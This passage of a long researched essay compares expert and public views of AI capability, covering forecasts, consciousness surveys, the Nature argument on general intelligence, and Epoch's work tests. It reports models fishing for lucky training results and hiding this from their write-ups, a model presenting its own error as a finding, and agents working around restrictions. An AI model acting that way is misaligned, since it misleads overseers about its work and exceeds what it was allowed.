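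That one measurement exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year, and by May the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only 18 and 24 minutes above it. The superforecasters' forecast will be the closest of the three if the record at the end of 2026 is above 3.45 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since May, so the record will very probably be above that, and all three groups probably guessed too low.

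The forecasts for eight-hour tasks look slower still. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings of the horizon. METR's long-run trend, based on the 50% horizon, was a doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a model would reach eight hours around February or March 2027. The superforecasters' date would then be about a year too late, the experts' about three years and the public's about ten. This calculation starts from a single model's result, which could be lucky, and the 80% horizon may not follow the same trend. But progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' 2030 to be right, and almost stop for the public's 2037.

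The public's forecast of three hours by the end of 2026 almost matched the experts', probably because everyone knew that the record was 1.5 hours. But the public didn't expect eight hours until 2037, seven years later than the experts did. That would mean a doubling about every seven years, after a doubling from 1.5 to three hours within eight months. The public seems to have accepted the recent trend and then assumed that it would soon end. Experts and superforecasters also assumed a slowdown, but a milder one.

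Experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated AI's progress on METR's benchmark, the public by the most. A person who did so can still be right to doubt AI elsewhere, because METR's tasks are software problems with answers that a computer can check, and everyday work is often messier. Missing one date also doesn't prove that a forecaster was foolish, since someone who saw an even chance of AI reaching eight hours by 2030 also saw some chance of it much earlier.

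### Consciousness and creativity

The public gives AI more credit than researchers do on one question, whether AI already has subjective experience. This comparison uses median answers. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one sees and hears things and feels pleasure or pain, which is what philosophers usually mean by consciousness.

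| Chance of AI with subjective experience | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The differences over the next decade are small, and when Dreksler and colleagues combined each person's forecasts into one timeline, they found no significant difference between the groups. The groups differ most clearly on whether AI will ever have subjective experience. A 25% chance of "never" is substantial, and it suggests that many people think a machine can't have experience, however advanced it becomes. Both groups gave about a 60% chance that anyone could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience.

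The groups differed more sharply over what an AI system could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. This may be one reason the two groups judge AI differently. Someone who thinks a good judge must be able to feel, and is sure a chatbot can't, doesn't need to consider how well the chatbot reasons about a case. A researcher who is just as sure that the chatbot feels nothing can still conclude that it would make a competent judge.

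Beliefs about what requires experience are also harder to change with a demonstration. A person who thinks AI can't write a working program may change their mind after seeing it write one. But a skeptic who reads a good novel by an AI model might only conclude that it is a clever imitation, or that writing novels takes less feeling than they had thought.

The public favored more caution than researchers did. Of the adults surveyed, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were split almost evenly. Few people in either group wanted no regulation, and majorities of both thought developers should start putting safeguards in place now (85% of the public and 68% of researchers).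 The two groups disagreed mostly over how strict the rules should be and how soon they should come.

Loakman and Lin asked practitioners and the public about AI's abilities, and practitioners gave AI more credit on every one. The figures are average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is the firmest no and 3 is neutral.

| Question | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of being creative? | 2.53 | 1.50 |
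| Is AI capable of generating art? | 2.49 | 1.61 |
| Is AI capable of thinking and being conscious? | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Will an AI system ever need protections similar to human rights? | 2.29 | 1.75 |

Every average is below 3, so both groups leaned toward no on every question. The largest gap was over creativity, where 74% of the public and 32% of practitioners strongly rejected the idea. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may define creativity as producing new ideas, which language models can do by recombining what they learned, while other people may expect intention and lived experience. If so, the groups disagree about the meaning of the word as much as about AI. Earlier experiments also found that people rate the same work lower when they think AI made it, so some respondents who called AI art impossible may have been expressing dislike of it.

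The two surveys found opposite gaps between the public and the experts on AI consciousness. Loakman and Lin's public was firmer than the practitioners in saying no, while Dreksler and colleagues' public saw a slightly higher chance than the researchers did that AI already had experiences. Differences in method could easily explain this. Loakman and Lin asked about thinking and consciousness in a single question, so a practitioner who believed that AI thinks but isn't conscious had no accurate answer. Their public was also a mostly European online sample with a very low opinion of AI. Dreksler and colleagues' American sample is the better guide to the general population, but it was two and a half years old by the end of 2026, and millions of people have since talked to much more capable chatbots.

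## Are today's language models generally intelligent?

The best models of late 2026 are generally intelligent if that means being good at many kinds of mental task, but not if it means matching people at most paid work. If it means being able to learn a new skill the way a person does, it is too early to tell. Much of the published argument is about which of these abilities should count as general intelligence.

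The best-known argument that today's language models are generally intelligent appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence clear. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, who works on machine learning, and the linguist Leon Bergen. The four spent a year discussing the question at the University of California San Diego.

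### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear examples. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. They look for enough breadth (ability in many areas, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and enough depth (doing well in each of them).

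Johnson, who wrote about the argument in an article for the university, lists four things they say general intelligence doesn't require. A system doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or master everything, since no individual does. It also doesn't have to think the way a brain does or surpass people.

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
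2. We judge that a person has it from what they say and do, without looking inside their head.
3. We should judge a machine by the same standard.
4. Current LLMs show as much breadth and depth as people whom we call generally intelligent.
5. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation of what LLMs do, as it is for people.

The first premise is an assumption. Chen and colleagues mention the view that not even humans have general intelligence, but set it aside as too far from the usual debate about AI. That seems reasonable here, because engineers who say that LLMs are generally intelligent also assume that people are.

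Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. In March 2025 another San Diego team found that judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February Chen and colleagues claimed that LLMs had reached the first two tiers and that the third was more than we require of people.

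Passing the Turing test is the weakest of this evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, point out that a much simpler chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges. Results from the expert tier are stronger evidence, but most of its tests have short answers that can be marked. Practical reasoning is harder to mark, and models have done badly on recent tests of it.

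### Objections about what LLMs lack

Critics say that LLMs lack something essential to general intelligence. Chen and colleagues usually reply that people lack it too, or could lack it and still be generally intelligent. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, quotes several of these replies, and philosophers dispute them in the comments.

One complaint is that LLMs hallucinate. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the two are different, because a model that picks the wrong statistical association makes mistakes no person would make. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, while a model's errors are unpredictable. Chen and colleagues are right that making mistakes doesn't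 rule out general intelligence. Whether a model's errors are predictable still matters for the separate question of how far to rely on it.

LLMs also need far more examples than a child does to learn a language. Chen and colleagues compare two chess masters, one who took ten years to reach that level and one who took a year, and say that they are equally good players. The comparison works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not if, as François Chollet holds, intelligence is the efficiency of learning. On his view, the quicker player is more intelligent. Freschi thinks the difference in data is so large that the child must be doing something different, recognizing patterns where the model relies on quantity.

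The reply about agency is the least developed. Chen and colleagues concede that present-day LLMs don't form goals of their own or start anything unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, suggests instead that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge from one area to another, forming new goals when circumstances change and pursuing them adaptively. On that account, the oracle isn't generally intelligent. Conner doesn't prove that his account is right, but he is correct that the reply mostly asserts the opposite rather than arguing for it.

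Chen and colleagues say that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his mind. Conner answers that Hawking did have a body. He also grew up with the full use of it, since his illness appeared when he was a young man, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement but not that it could develop without any. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but then reject bodily tasks as an "anthropocentric bias". They could reply that controlling a limb isn't a cognitive task, but roboticists who have worked on tasks such as folding laundry might disagree.

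Some critics argue that LLMs know only words, not the world the words describe. Chen and colleagues reply that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This ability can be tested by asking such questions, and LLMs answer many of them well. But the test assumes that correct answers are enough to show understanding, which John Searle disputed with his Chinese room argument. He imagined a man who follows a rule book to produce good answers in Chinese without understanding the language.

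In a discussion of the *Nature* article, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026), the philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter says legal scholars find that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges often have reasons they don't write down, and models learn from what judges write. This seems to limit what models can learn from text, though the same limit applies to law students, who are generally intelligent.

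Another example in that discussion comes from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labeled. They drew the possum well but put the labels in the wrong places, with "ear" pointing to a foot. A commenter who works in computer vision thought this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had typically attached the part that handles images after training the rest. The commenter expected models to label such drawings correctly within one to three years.

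### Does it matter how a machine gets its answers?

Some critics accept that LLMs behave intelligently but deny that this makes them intelligent. On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, uses an old thought experiment about a giant table that lists a sensible reply to everything a person could type. The table would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

The example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues argue only that intelligence is the best explanation for them. For LLMs, we can rule out the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible strings of 100 words. Even if all but a tiny fraction are nonsense, the sensible ones far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, so it couldn't have stored a reply to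 each string and must have produced most of its answers in some other way.

Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that something is a fruit. It wouldn't be enough if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. LLMs are a similar case, because developers trained them to produce the sort of text that intelligent people write. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to pass a test and then judge it by the same test.

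This is a good reason to discount a fluent conversation but a poor reason to discount a working program or a valid proof, because an imitation of a valid proof that passes every check is a valid proof. Salvaggio accepts something close to this for programming. Code either runs or doesn't, he writes, so a machine that only seems able to program is hard to tell apart from one that can. He thinks the difference matters for work such as consoling a lonely person, where the words are supposed to come from someone who understands.

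Alfredo Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), makes the objection about mechanism most directly. He says that Chen and colleagues judge people and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting text. That principle is enough to explain what an LLM does, he argues, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He would accept that AGI exists if a system did something its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

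Vannacci is right that we know much more about how LLMs came to exist than about how minds did. But we can't tell whether a model can find the bug in a particular program just from knowing that it predicts text. We would need to know what the model learned, and Bergen says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful". Natural selection and the chemistry of neurons presumably explain human behavior too, and a complete explanation of that kind wouldn't show that people aren't intelligent.

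His test also implies that a system could never pass if engineers understood every step inside it, whatever it did, but that a less-understood copy with the same abilities might pass. That makes AGI depend on our ignorance, which can't be what anyone wants to know when they ask whether a machine is generally intelligent.

A commenter in the Leiter Reports discussion raises the more awkward question of what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. The commenter suspects that marketing departments invented "an LLM" as a unit, and doubts that any natural line separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation from another with the same model. That goes too far, since developers can say exactly which file of numbers they are running. But people do credit "the AI" with work that a model, the software around it and a human supervisor did together, and a claim that is true of one of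 these may be false of another.

### The slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI"

The blogger who wrote *Turing cycles* objects more to the question than to the answer. Chen and colleagues begin with general intelligence and slip into talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second term literally adds only "artificial" to the first, but it has come to suggest something far beyond ordinary AI, such as C-3PO from *Star Wars* or the superintelligence that was supposed to transform the world. Chen and colleagues distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but the blogger thinks the term still brings such things to mind.

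This is a fair criticism of the word, and it bears on the gap between the public and engineers. Robin Sloan, the novelist who dates AGI to 2020, uses the term in its plain sense. A person who hears that AGI has arrived may reasonably picture an independent mechanical colleague, look at the chatbot on their phone and conclude that someone is lying. The criticism doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' argument, which would be just as strong or weak without the term "AGI".

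The blogger also describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On this view, today's language models are generally intelligent in one sense and not in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly criticizes the habit of placing every mind on a single line, with narrow AI below people and AGI level with them. If abilities don't line up that way, a system can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, and no single point on the line is "human-level".

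Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus object to the definition on historical grounds. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who announce its arrival have weakened the term. One of the definitions they cite is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

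score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore count most. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The formula could rank two systems in principle, but it sets no threshold for AGI, so it can't show whether today's models have reached it.

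Their argument about robustness is stronger. In one comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave firm verdicts even after being told that the evidence was uncertain. Comparing only the verdicts that matched would have missed this difference. The three authors also cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately when key information was missing, which suggests they weren't using it, and became unstable after small changes to the questions.

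Other parts of their article quickly became outdated. They wrote that models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning" and that mathematical successes came from recombining known techniques, often on obscure problems.

### The evidence for: proofs and long tasks

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The 17-million-line proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

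Less than a year earlier, the doubters had a good case. A commenter on Leiter Reports wrote that there was no reason to expect evidence of LLMs producing original proofs. Another quoted a recent paper on AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which concluded that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. That can't be said of the Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had worked on for more than 150 years. The proof may still only combine known techniques in a new way, but if that was enough to settle one of the hardest problems in mathematics, "it only recombines" is no longer much of an objection.

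Alpöge's guidance makes it harder to tell how much credit the AI deserves, but other results involved less guidance. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt and no further steering. According to Retraction Watch, the company posted 722 manuscripts in October with solutions to or progress on 372 of the problems, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of an error. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. These are research problems, so a professional mathematician would be delighted with that rate.

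Mathematical ability alone doesn't make a system general, just as mastering Go didn't make AlphaGo general. But Claude and the GPT models also write software, summarize contracts and answer questions about rashes. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which any paying customer can use, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He recommends it for hard, long or complex jobs but thinks it is hardly better than a cheaper Claude model for "a thousand household uses".

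Models can also handle much longer tasks. By February, METR's 50% time horizon had reached nearly two working days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is presumably partly because a human comparison requires skilled people willing to spend days or weeks on each task.

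Games give some evidence from outside mathematics and code. Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, was hard for even the strongest models in the spring of 2026. Six months later they won more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The game is a closed world with fixed rules, but it rewards planning many turns ahead, which critics used to list among the things LLMs couldn't do.

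### The evidence against: ordinary work

The models did worse in another test described in the same newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

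In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced none. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's chart style but still crammed so much into one graphic that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but you would hope they'd be suspicious when a fifth of the runs came back blank. Astra's mistake was a failure of practical reasoning, which Chen and colleagues include in their account of general intelligence.

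*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on November 17, reports results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

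"None on any task" sounds more absolute than it is. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the list will contain only tasks that models fail. The best average score also rose from 65% to 82% in under a month, if the two rounds are comparable. The standard is also demanding because the tasks span several people's jobs. Epoch's designers don't write its research articles, for example, so a model that scored 82% across the whole list might well beat any one staff member who had to do all of it.

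In its other test, Epoch examined whether a model could invent something. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a recent human-authored paper on SDPO, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the paper, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, no internet access, and instructions to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the gains from their methods with those from SDPO.

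Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, mostly by copying older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their methods look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, did better but still fell short of the original.

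This is good evidence that models can't yet do a whole research project unaided, but much weaker evidence that they lack general intelligence. Epoch compared the models with a paper that had succeeded, and most attempts by human researchers don't produce a method that good. To know how bad 15% is, we'd need to know what a typical researcher achieves with the same computing time and no internet. Nearly all people would score zero, even though they are generally intelligent. Some human researchers also fish for lucky results.

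Epoch is one small organization with its own preferences, so a test using other people's jobs is a useful check. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's rate is about six times the original record, but it still failed on about five out of six projects. Newer models would very likely do better.

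### Four definitions of AGI

Whether people say AGI has arrived depends heavily on which definition they use. The verdicts below apply to the strongest public systems as of December 2026.

| AGI means | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence across many kinds of mental task, as Chen and colleagues define it | Met | Expert-level results in mathematics, science, programming and language from the same models |
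| Matching or beating people at most economically valuable work | Not met | 15.8% of freelance projects for Fable 5; no task up to standard in the tests by Hong |
| Learning new skills on the job | Can't yet be judged | Large gains from practice at one board game |
| Acting independently, including choosing its own goals | Not met | Agents work for hours unaided, but on tasks that someone gave them |

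The first verdict depends on accepting uneven results. Practical reasoning is the weakest of the areas that Chen and colleagues list, and someone who wanted strong performance in every area could fairly say the definition is not quite met. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, takes a similar position. Mowshowitz reports that Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superb at some things and poor at others.

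The second verdict is the clearest. OpenAI's definition uses this kind of standard, and a commercial agreement has depended on it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of experts verified the declaration. Chen and colleagues think such standards measure profitability rather than intelligence. They are partly right, since an employer may reject an intelligent worker who costs too much. But their objection doesn't explain the failures at Epoch, where graders were judging quality.

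The ability to learn on the job has changed most recently. An LLM's internal connections normally stay fixed after training, so it can improve during a job only by using notes, files or the conversation so far. Epoch tested this by having models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially, and that they gained almost as much as people did. Playing one game ten times is very different from a new employee's first year, and nobody yet has a good test of learning over months. Still, someone who ruled out this ability in early 2026 should be less sure now.

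When most people imagine AGI, they may have in mind a system that acts independently. The strongest advocates for calling today's models generally intelligent concede more on this definition than on any other. Chen and colleagues say that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. Some agents have, alarmingly, worked around restrictions to finish a job, but an agent that breaks a rule to do what someone asked still hasn't chosen its own goal. Independence may come from a better harness and more permission, without any gain in intelligence. A company could instruct an agent to find useful work and do it, and people would then have to argue about whether that counts as acting independently.

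### How two people can share the facts and disagree

An engineer who says that LLMs are generally intelligent and a skeptic who says that they aren't can accept all of this evidence and still disagree, partly because they combine scores across tasks in different ways. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 at mathematics, programming and writing, but 15 at running a project, while a capable person scores 60 at all four. The model's average is 75, which is higher than the person's, but its lowest score is much lower.

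| | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 75 | 15 |
| Person | 60 | 60 |

The engineer compares average scores and puts the model ahead, while the skeptic compares the lowest scores, because a project goes wrong at its weakest point, and puts the person far ahead. Real test results also depend on how they are scored. A reader of the article by Hong and colleagues, writing as Foundation's Edge, described a set of tests covering ten mental abilities on which GPT-5 scored about 57%, or roughly 24% under a scoring method that penalizes uneven results.

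The word "jagged" appeals to both sides because the same uneven abilities can strike people as impressive or deficient. Mollick applies it to "AGI". The Yale Review's skeptical essay *Jagged Intelligence* is subtitled "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs".

Engineers and skeptics may also disagree about how much credit the human supervisor deserves. While Scott Shambaugh's agent was fixing the matplotlib bug, he looked at the plots and told it that they were still wrong. Two readings fit what happened. The engineer sees ordinary teamwork, since people need feedback too, while the skeptic thinks that noticing the error was the part that took judgment, and that Shambaugh supplied it.

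Finally, the skeptic may share Vannacci's view that a text predictor can't be intelligent, whatever it produces. No further proof or program will change that skeptic's mind, because the disagreement isn't about ability. An engineer could find out which kind of skeptic they are talking to by asking what a model would have to do to count as intelligent. Some skeptics will name a task, such as running a real project for six months without a blunder that a competent person would have caught. Those skeptics disagree with the engineer much less than it seems, and both would probably advise a manager today to try the agent on the hard bug and keep a person in charge of the project.

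## Do better tools and different tasks explain the gap?

People who disagree about what AI can do have often used different products for different jobs. Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding team and later directed AI at Tesla, argued in an April 2026 post on X that this accounts for much of the disagreement. He was replying to someone who had written that awe at AI is "perfectly correlated with how much you use AI to code."

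### Karpathy's two claims

Karpathy thinks many people tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025 and gave that experience too much weight. They laugh at made-up facts and at videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing on simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash (the car has to be there). Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) summarizes him as saying that people let a single session define their view, which is a little stronger than what he wrote.

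He also claims that better tools alone wouldn't impress everyone. Even someone who pays $200 a month will notice the biggest improvements in technical work, because models have improved less at searching, writing and giving advice. The people most impressed are therefore those who use frontier agents professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

A person can have a good tool but not a suitable task, or the reverse. On Karpathy's account, a novelist on the most expensive plan would see only modest progress, even though she has an excellent tool. A student who pastes code from a free chatbot has a suitable task but a weak tool. Neither would be as impressed as a programmer who watches an agent restructure a whole codebase in an hour.

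Statements collected by Willison show that Karpathy's opinion changed as the tools did. In October 2025 Karpathy said it would take about a decade to turn AI agents into something like an employee. He had also found coding agents unhelpful on nanochat, his small project for training a chatbot, because its code was unlike most code on the internet. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since." He was already an AI expert in October, so a better understanding of the technology can't explain the change. But his February statement was about programming and didn't mention AGI.

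### Why models improve faster at code

Karpathy's main explanation for the uneven progress is verifiable rewards. With code, training can work like this.

1. The developer gives the model a programming problem and prepares tests for the solution.
2. The model writes many attempts.
3. A computer runs the tests on each attempt, which either passes or fails.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections, so that the steps in passing attempts become more likely and the steps in failing attempts become less likely.
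5. The developer repeats this with thousands of other problems.

In a simple version of step 4, the size and direction of the adjustment for each attempt is

adjustment = reward − average reward

Suppose a passing attempt earns 1, a failing attempt earns 0, and 10 attempts out of 100 pass. The average reward is 0.1, so the adjustment is +0.9 for each pass and −0.1 for each failure. Once 90 attempts out of 100 pass, the adjustment for a pass is only +0.1. The model then has little left to learn from that problem, and the developer can switch to harder ones. Nobody has to read the code, so the process can run day and night.

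No automatic test can establish that an essay is good. Developers can ask people to rate essays, but people are slow, disagree with each other and may prefer an essay that flatters them. Developers can also train a second model to imitate the raters, which is faster, but the language model may then learn to write whatever the second model scores highly, even if readers wouldn't like it.

In November 2025 Karpathy listed three conditions a task must meet before a model can practice it. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. Programming puzzles meet all three conditions, while essays meet only the first two. Advising a couple about their marriage meets none, because the couple can't start over and try different advice.

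Automatic checks also help once a model is in use, but a novelist has no such checks for whether a chapter is moving. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's software for generating web pages. The agent ran about 120 experiments, with 974 automated tests to catch anything it broke, and made Liquid 53% faster on the benchmark.

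This account has limits. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, so Scott Shambaugh's agent could report a finished repair while the plot was still wrong. Computers can also check some work outside programming, such as the totals in a set of accounts or whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, so AI may improve at some office work as it has at programming.

A simpler explanation may be that chatbots already did many everyday tasks well, so people notice less progress at them. A chatbot that gave a good pancake recipe in 2025 was unlikely to impress anyone with a better one in 2026. Mowshowitz's opinion that Claude Fable 5.2 is hardly better than a cheaper model for "a thousand household uses" fits either explanation.

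Karpathy's other reason is that businesses pay more for technical abilities, so the largest part of a company's team works on improving them. Willison cites a *Financial Times* story in which Anthropic told investors it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year. Each brings in at least as much as about 400 people on a $20 monthly plan. That is a reason for a company to put businesses first, but the figures don't show how much of their spending goes on coding.

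### How many people have seen the best models?

One company's AI products can differ widely in ability. In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about two years earlier. When he asked voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. He thought many people would not realize they were using an older model, because an AI you can talk to feels like it should be the smartest one. At the same time, OpenAI was selling programmers an agent that could work on a codebase for an hour.

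OpenAI has since fixed this. Willison (2026) reported in July that voice mode had a new model, GPT-Live, which passes harder questions to a frontier model and keeps talking while it waits. Voice was never the usual way to use a chatbot, and voice mode mattered more as a source of funny videos, which people could watch without using it.

The best data on access come from a survey of 2,021 US adults that Ipsos (2026) ran for Epoch AI in March, using a probability sample. Ipsos asked about particular tasks only if people had used an AI service in the past week, and about half had.

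| Answer | Among | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a ChatGPT subscription | All adults | 4% |
| Have one through an employer or school | All adults | 3% |
| Pay for a Claude subscription | All adults | 1% |
| Have one through an employer or school | All adults | 1% |
| Have ever used AI to look up information | Past-week users | 80% |
| Have ever used it to write or edit text | Past-week users | 59% |
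| Have ever used it for technical work | Past-week users | 37% |
| Have ever had a voice conversation with it | Past-week users | 15% |
| Have ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously | Past-week users | 9% |

Only 9% of recent users, or between 4% and 5% of all adults, had ever used anything like an agent. This strongly supports Karpathy's claim about tools, because most people in March 2026 had never used the products that had convinced the enthusiasts.

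This survey gives less support to the claim about tasks, because 37% of recent users had tried AI for mathematics, data analysis or programming. Most of them must have done this without an agent. Many may have asked for help with one spreadsheet formula, since 62% of users said they gave AI only one or two quick tasks even on their busiest day with it that week. Some people counted as AI users may not have typed a question. When Ipsos asked Gemini users how they had reached it, the most common answer (47%) was an AI-written summary at the top of a Google search.

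Free users often don't know which model they are getting. Among recent users, 18% said that a service switched them to a weaker or slower version at least once or twice a month, and another 25% weren't sure whether this happened. A person who sees a bad answer after such a switch could easily blame AI in general.

Whether someone pays for AI is a poor indicator of whether they have a frontier agent. The most common paid service in the survey was Microsoft Copilot, which 5% of adults paid for and 10% had through work or school. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) suggests this is because Microsoft includes Copilot with its office software. Subscribers do tend to use AI more for work, however. Among employed users, 38% of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employers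 paid.

Other sources also show that few people pay for AI. CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI* reports that 3% of US households pay for personal use. CBS News cites figures from the bank PNC showing that most paying households spend $20 a month and few choose the more expensive "pro" plans. Yet a quarter of ChatGPT subscribers in the Ipsos survey said they had ChatGPT Pro. Some probably confused it with the $20 Plus plan, and 30% of subscribers said they didn't know which plan they had.

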